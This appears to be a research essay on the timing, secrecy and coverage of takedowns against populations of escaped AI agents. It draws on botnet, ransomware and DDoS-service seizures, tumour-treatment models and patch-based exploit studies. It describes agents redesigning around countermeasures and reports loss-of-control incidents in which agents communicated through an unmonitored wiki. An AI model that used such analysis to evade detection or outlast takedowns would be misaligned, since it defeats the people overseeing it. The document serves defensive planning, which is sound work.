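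The May wave also hit less than a quarter as many services, and most of these had already lost the bulk of their visitors, so there was less business left to disrupt. Unlike the other wave, it did not coincide with Christmas. The two waves differ in too many ways to show that repeated takedowns stop working because criminals adapt.

Police have kept seizing these services. They took down 27 in December 2024, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they seized 53 more domains. The market has survived, but *Assessing the Aftermath* covers attacks only until June 2023, so it can't show whether the later operations worked better or worse than the earlier ones.

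### Whether wider takedowns lasted longer

Critical-rate reasoning predicts that a takedown's effects will last longer if it reaches more of the network at once. The main cases only partly fit this prediction.

| Takedown | What it reached | How long the main effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS-for-hire services, 2018 | 15 domains | About six weeks |
| TrickBot, 2020 | 94 percent of known servers, but few infected computers | No long break |
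| Emotet, 2021 | The control network and the infected computers | Almost ten months |
| DDoS-for-hire services, 2022 | 49 domains, about half of all services | Six weeks at most |
| LockBit, 2024 | Servers, accounts, money and reputation | About 19 months until the relaunch |
| Lumma, 2025 | About 2,300 domains and the main server | One or two months |

Emotet and TrickBot are the most useful comparison. Both were large botnets that sold access to other criminals, and the operations against them took place about three months apart. In Emotet's case police also reached the infected computers, and it disappeared for much longer. This supports the view that covering the whole population matters more than the share of servers seized or the speed of each seizure. But this is only one pair of cases, and the two groups may have differed in how much they wanted to return.

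By contrast, the effect of the 2022 wave of DDoS-for-hire takedowns lasted no longer than that of the 2018 takedown, even though the 2022 wave seized more than three times as many domains. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) used traffic from a major internet exchange point and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 takedown. A wider takedown may add little if it leaves out the largest services and does nothing to reduce demand.

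None of these operations tests whether gradual pressure would have worked worse, since all of them struck hard from the start. The closest example of a mild, sustained measure, which lasted longer than the seizures, was a campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency ran search advertisements warning people who looked for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Because the advertisements discouraged customers without giving operators a defense to get around, they provide little evidence about a countermeasure that agents could study.

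### How far criminals resemble AI agents

The best-known cases make takedowns look less effective than they are, because networks that return get more attention than networks that disappear. Almost half of the services from the December wave never came back, which researchers know only because they had a list of them beforehand. No similar list exists for botnets or ransomware groups. Even a complete list would not show why a group disappeared, since criminals also retire, quarrel or start again under another name.

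Some of the missing operators had been scared off. The day after the December seizures, one wrote that the business was risky and unsustainable, and others offered their source code for sale. LockBit's affiliates had to worry that the police knew who they were and that the group could not protect them. Trend Micro thinks this damage to LockBit's reputation did more than the technical takedown. It also thinks ordinary botnets recover more easily because their customers care mainly about whether the product works. AI agents would not fear prison, so the LockBit operation is probably a poor guide to how long a takedown of agents would last. Defenders could still try to make agents distrust one another's messages by planting false ones, but there is no evidence yet on how well that would work.

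People also redesign more slowly than AI agents might. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the group's leaked database, finds that affiliates adopted new capabilities within weeks. For DDoS-for-hire services, part of the delay seems not to be technical. In May, the typical service took 42 hours to return, but only two hours to get back online after registering a domain. Some operators had waited to see what the police would do next. Agents might skip this wait and return within an hour or two, unless a registrar or another outside institution delayed them.

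In one respect, the record of criminal takedowns is too pessimistic about defense against AI. Even if police cleaned every computer infected with Emotet, the people who wrote it could start again. A takedown that reached every copy in an AI population would also remove the designers, because the copies themselves do the designing.

In another respect, the record makes defense against AI agents look too easy. Infected computers in a botnet usually need instructions from a server, so defenders can make them much less dangerous by cutting off the server, without cleaning the computers themselves. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines remained infected years after defenders had cut the Conficker botnet off from its controllers. Those machines could do little on their own, but AI agents that carry their own model would not need a server.

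## Decisions on which the two approaches disagree

Defenders facing AI agents would have to make the same decisions as the police who took down Emotet and LockBit: when to strike, how much to reveal beforehand and how long to keep up the pressure. A defender who reasons from critical rates would often choose differently from one who starts from an adversary model, and in each case the better choice depends on something defenders could measure.

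### Whether to use a partial measure now

Suppose defenders can remove 60 percent of all copies today, and in ten days will have a stronger measure that removes 95 percent. They can use both measures, or wait and use only the stronger one.

Critical-rate reasoning favors waiting, because a weaker strike today would leave many surviving agents with ten days to study it. Some security engineers assume that the enemy already knows the defense, and they would strike today. On that assumption, waiting preserves no surprise, and an early strike at least shows defenders how the agents react.

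The table starts with 10,000 copies that double every five days.

| Share the later strike removes if defenders also strike today | Copies left after striking twice | Copies left after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 87.5% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 3,200 | 2,000 |

Acting now leaves fewer copies than waiting unless it cuts the later strike's effect to 87.5 percent or less. At 87.5 percent, 40 percent of the copies survive the first strike and 12.5 percent of those survive the second. That leaves 5 percent of the copies (0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05), the same share that would survive after waiting. The growth rate doesn't change this break-even point, as long as it is the same in both cases.

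These figures are illustrative, and they leave out the harm done while waiting, which is a reason to act now. If harm is proportional to the number of copies running, the early strike prevents 60 percent of the harm over the ten days. Even if the later strike removes only 80 percent of the copies, the 1,200 extra surviving copies would need 20 more days of unchecked growth to do as much harm as the early strike prevented.

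The stronger a measure would be after a wait, the less weakening defenders can accept to use it early. A measure that would remove 99.9 percent of copies after a wait must still remove 99.75 percent if used early, while one that would remove 70 percent need only remove 25 percent. If the later measure could remove every copy, any weakening might leave survivors, so defenders should wait unless the harm in the meantime would be too great.

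Cancer research gives some idea of how a weak first strike affects a strong second one. *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* (Patil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) models tumors that doctors treat with one drug and then another. In the model, when doctors switched drugs while the tumor was still shrinking, a weaker first drug widened the range of tumor sizes at which switching gave at least an 80 percent chance of eliminating the cancer. But it also lowered the chance of success from 99 to 94 percent when doctors switched at the best moment.

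The weaker drug helped because a few cells already resisted the second drug, and that resistance slowed their growth. A slower first treatment gave these cells more time to die out. The advantage disappeared when Patil and colleagues removed both the growth penalty and the cells that were resistant at the start. AI agents can store a variant as a file using almost no resources, so defenders shouldn't expect the same benefit.

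### When a measure may work only once

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies a similar choice from the attacker's side. The attacker has a secret way into a computer system and must decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. The stealth of this resource, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't.

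The attacker picks a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain from using the resource when they do, and w the value today of one unit of gain next year. Then:

value of the resource = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which a die roll sets the stakes each year, with w at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is only 10 percent, the attacker should use the resource even on a roll of 1, because it will probably be useless next year anyway. At 80 percent persistence the attacker should wait for at least a 3, and at 100 percent for at least a 4. High stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence at 80 percent and stealth at 70 percent, the attacker should again use the resource on any roll.

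Waiting also makes more sense when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the best threshold at 80 percent persistence rises from a roll of 3 to a roll of 4.

One of Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases shows the disadvantage of acting too soon. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China supplied 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the threat for a more important dispute.

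Defenders face the same problem with a countermeasure that agents can learn to evade. But the model draws each year's stakes independently of earlier stakes and of what the attacker did before, whereas a growing AI population raises the stakes each day that defenders wait. Defenders therefore have less reason to be patient than they would in the die game.

Defenders therefore need to know how much an early measure would weaken the later one. They could test this in an isolated network by exposing one group of agents to both measures and another group only to the second. If the second measure removed 93 percent of the first group and 95 percent of the other, acting now would be the better choice in the example above. If it removed only 70 percent of the first group, waiting would be better, provided the population could do little harm in ten days.

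### Whether to keep a measure secret

Surprise lengthens the redesign time and makes it harder for agents to have the right variant ready. This matters most in a sudden strike. In a model of a changing environment, *Adapt or perish* (2020) finds that if conditions become lethal to the original type all at once, only variants that already exist can rescue the population.

Engineers who follow Kerckhoffs would object that few people have checked a secret measure, so it may not work. Suppose an untested measure has a 30 percent chance of a serious fault. Testing would let engineers find and fix the fault, but has a 10 percent chance of leaking the measure to the agents, who would then defeat it. The measure would work 70 percent of the time without a test and 90 percent with one. Under these assumptions, testing is worthwhile whenever a fault is more likely than a leak. Faults are common, at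 least in defenses against adversarial examples, where Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 they examined, but nobody knows how often a test in an isolated network would leak the measure.

A defensive measure usually stops being secret when defenders first use it, and opponents can learn from it quickly, as with software patches. Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see what changed and may be able to work out the flaw it fixed. Attackers can then exploit that flaw on machines that have not yet been patched.

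In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work, using patches for five Microsoft programs, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. The security company Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that a fully working attack takes many steps and that the researchers had automated only one of them, and only in certain cases.

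AI models have since automated many more of those steps. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models patches for 18 flaws in the Firefox browser and 21 in Windows. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced working attacks for eight flaws in each group. The first Firefox attack took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. The Windows attacks cost about $2,000 each. By comparison, attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant.

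Defenders distribute patches much more slowly than this. Under Microsoft's automatic patching service for organizations, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of enrolled devices, and the service doesn't force a restart until day 11. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their source code a median of 19 days before releasing them to users. For most of that time, an attacker could study a fix that users did not yet have.

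The test has limits. Xiao and colleagues switched off the models' safeguards and attacked one component of Firefox outside the full browser. A real attacker must also find targets, reach them and avoid detection. The models produced no working attack for more than half of the patches in each group. But for the rest, the hardest step of an attack now takes hours, while defenders still take days to roll out the patch.

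Brumley and colleagues warned that staggered distribution gives an advantage to whoever receives a patch first. AI agents would gain the same advantage if defenders introduced a countermeasure one network at a time.

Defenders can reduce the problem by separating delivery from activation. In lecture slides, Brumley (2011) suggested sending patches in encrypted form and releasing the key later. Every machine that had received the patch could then install it at almost the same time, although offline machines would miss the key. He also suggested disguising what a patch changes, but noted that this might slow the program and might not be enough. For a takedown, cloud providers could similarly distribute encrypted detection rules in advance and activate them all at once.

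A secret can also lose its value before anyone uses it. People who find a software flaw usually give the developer up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks this practice is outdated, partly because the person who finds a flaw is probably no longer the only one who knows about it. The agents may likewise think of a secret countermeasure independently, especially if they run on the same models that helped design it.

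*Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* gives a formula for this loss when defenders hide real machines among decoys. An attacker who learns at a rate κ has a 1 − exp(−κt) chance of correctly identifying the real machines after time t. Rearranging the decoys resets the attacker's knowledge. With κ at 0.1 per day, the chance reaches 63 percent after ten days and averages 37 percent over that period. Rearranging the decoys every two days would keep the average at about 9 percent.

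Whether to keep a measure secret depends on how long agents that know about it would need to get around it. If a takedown can reach every copy in six hours and informed agents need two days to evade it, secrecy adds little, and defenders could share the design widely so that more networks adopt it. If informed agents need only one hour but uninformed ones need a day, the takedown works only as a surprise. Defenders should then restrict the design to a few testers and plan on using it once.

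### Whether to keep up the pressure or save it

Under critical-rate reasoning, a defender who can't keep increasing pressure faster than the critical rate should hold its resources back for one decisive strike. The U.S. military has adopted nearly the opposite approach toward foreign hackers.

U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, announced a doctrine of persistent engagement in 2018. Its forces were to contest adversaries continuously and as close as possible to where those adversaries operate, instead of preparing for a crisis. *Persistent Engagement* (Schneider, 2019) describes the doctrine as a rejection of earlier strategies that relied on deterrence and international norms. The doctrine includes "defend forward", under which American forces may act outside their own networks to counter a foreign operation, even before it begins.

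Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, accept that the threat of retaliation seems to discourage rare cyberattacks as serious as an armed attack. But most hostile activity consists of smaller operations whose gains add up to a lot. A country that waits for an attack serious enough to punish leaves its adversaries free to choose when and where to act. Fischerkeller and Harknett therefore want the United States to keep finding weaknesses before adversaries exploit them, and to exploit its adversaries' weaknesses.

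Fischerkeller and Harknett's main evidence is that American strategy prioritized deterrence for 15 years while hostile operations became more frequent and sophisticated. Several senators blamed poor execution of that strategy, but Fischerkeller and Harknett blame the strategy itself. Attacks might also have increased because much more of life had moved online, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right. Nor does deterrence's poor record show that constant pressure works better.

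There is little direct evidence that persistent engagement works. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly acted against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that tried to influence American voters. Schneider reports that the team behind the operation became permanent, but gives no estimate of how much interference it prevented.

More recent figures mostly count activity. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) notes that the command's leader did not elaborate on the 8,000 figure. In the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd told senators that American teams also made more than two dozen visits to other countries in 2025 to look for intruders on their networks. These teams often publish samples of the malware they find so that defenders everywhere can recognize it. Rudd says that sharing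 information with more than a hundred companies makes adversaries' campaigns more expensive, but he does not say by how much.

The doctrine's critics have focused on escalation and priorities. James Miller and Neil Pollard argued that its supporters were too confident that constant clashes would stay below the level of armed conflict. Schneider finds some support for the doctrine in studies of past incidents, survey experiments and war games, which suggest that cyber operations rarely lead to war. She adds that the risk is not zero, since Israel had recently bombed Hamas hackers.

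In *What Is Absent From the U.S. Cyber Command 'Vision'*, Lin and Smeets (2018) criticized the strategy document behind the doctrine. According to Schneider, they objected that the document promised engagement everywhere and at all times without setting priorities. That is still a problem eight years later. Cyber Command now controls nearly $4 billion of the defense budget, yet Rudd describes its forces as too small for the threat.

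Schneider objects that nobody has defined success. She asks when the team that counters Russian interference will have finished its work, and whether to judge its success by the safety of election data, by Russia's influence on social media or by public trust in elections. Cyber Command's aim of "operational advantage" doesn't resolve this, because it could gain an advantage in conducting operations without making the country safer.

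The doctrine assumes an opponent that defenders can't eliminate. Russia and China will still exist after any cyber operation, so constant pressure may be the best available option. An AI population, however, could disappear if defenders reached every copy. If a single strike can do that, defenders have good reason to save their best measures for it. But if some copies will always survive, or new ones keep escaping, defenders are in much the same position as Cyber Command.

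In that position, steady removal does have an advantage. Suppose a population doubles every five days and defenders want to hold it at 1,000 copies. Removing about 13 percent every day would keep it there. Removing 75 percent every ten days would also bring the population back to 1,000 each time, but it would climb to 4,000 in between and average about 2,160. Steady removal would therefore more than halve the harm if the agents learned no more from many small losses than from one large loss.

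Defenders can also wait too long to strike if the population is growing. In the model of Patil and colleagues, two treatments have a 95 percent chance of eliminating a tumor only if it starts with fewer than about seven million cells. For one treatment, the limit is a thousand to ten thousand times lower. Above 100 million cells, even two treatments have at most a 40 percent chance. These numbers won't carry over to AI, but if defenders hold back while a population grows, it may become too large for any strike to eliminate.

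Defenders can partly follow both approaches, because only some of their resources can be saved for later. An analyst's unused hour is lost, but an undisclosed countermeasure may stay effective for months. Defenders can therefore apply constant pressure with measures the agents already know and hold back the ones they don't. This reveals little to the agents and keeps their population smaller until the reserved measures are ready.

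Defenders would still need to check whether the agents were learning from the constant pressure. One way is to track how long agents take to get around each successive measure. If the time fell from ten days to eight, then five, then two, the agents would be getting better at redesign, and defenders should strike less often or change their methods. If it stayed near ten days or rose, the pressure would be hurting the agents more than it helped them learn. The measures must be similarly hard to get around, or a falling time could reflect weaker defenses.

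### What defenders should measure

Someone using critical-rate reasoning mainly needs to know response time and coverage, and to compare them with the redesign time. Someone using an adversary model needs to know what resources an attack requires and how much the agents know about the defense. Most of these measurements are useful under both approaches.

| Measurement | Use in critical-rate reasoning | Use in an adversary model |
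|---|---|---|
| Response time | Whether defenders can finish before the agents have a new variant | How long agents keep control of a machine |
| Coverage | How many copies survive | How many targets remain to repay the cost of an attack |
| Redesign time | How fast the population has to shrink | How long a measure stays useful once the agents know it |
| Cost of a successful attack | Whether agents that fund themselves can replace lost copies | Whether attacking is worthwhile |
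| The agents' knowledge | Whether they could have prepared a variant | Which secrets defenders need to replace |

Patch coverage affects the attacker's costs as well as how many copies could survive. Suppose a working attack costs $2,000 to develop, roughly what the Windows attacks cost, and can be reused on every unpatched machine. If a million machines need the patch and 90 percent have it, the attacker can spread the cost over the remaining 100,000, at two cents each. At 99.9 percent coverage, only 1,000 machines remain and the cost rises to $2 each. One defender would use the coverage figure to estimate how many machines could still harbor copies, while the other would use it to judge whether attacking those machines would pay.

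Coverage is hard to measure because defenders can't count the copies they fail to find. They could plant harmless test agents on their networks and record how many a sweep detects. But a sweep that misses 3 percent of copies would still have about a 5 percent chance of detecting all of 100 test agents, and it would leave behind about 300 of 10,000 real copies. To show with 95 percent confidence that a sweep finds at least 99.99 percent of copies, defenders would have to plant about 30,000 test agents and find every one. The test agents would also have to be as hard to find as real copies.

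The same test would show how long detection takes, which response time leaves out because it starts only at the first sign of a problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies locked down their systems quickly after this summer's incidents but have been slower to improve their ability to detect a loss of control. Automatic shutdown can't help until something triggers it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that OpenAI's agents also communicated through an old wiki, so defenders have to look beyond the channels they already know about.

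Timed adaptive testing would provide the most useful single measurement if testers also recorded how much computing the first success took and repeated the test with agents that had to discover the defensive measure for themselves. The hours to the first success would give the redesign time, and the computing used would give its cost. Comparing agents that were told about the measure with those that had to discover it would show how much secrecy helps the defender.

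The patch study comes close to such a test. It recorded how long the models took and what the Windows attacks cost, and compared the times with how quickly patches reach machines. A defender who reasons from critical rates would notice that the attacks took hours while the patches took days. A defender who starts from an adversary model would notice that $2,000 is too little to deter many attackers. Both would have reason to speed up patching, but the second would also look for ways to make attacks more expensive, such as protections that block a whole class of flaws at once.
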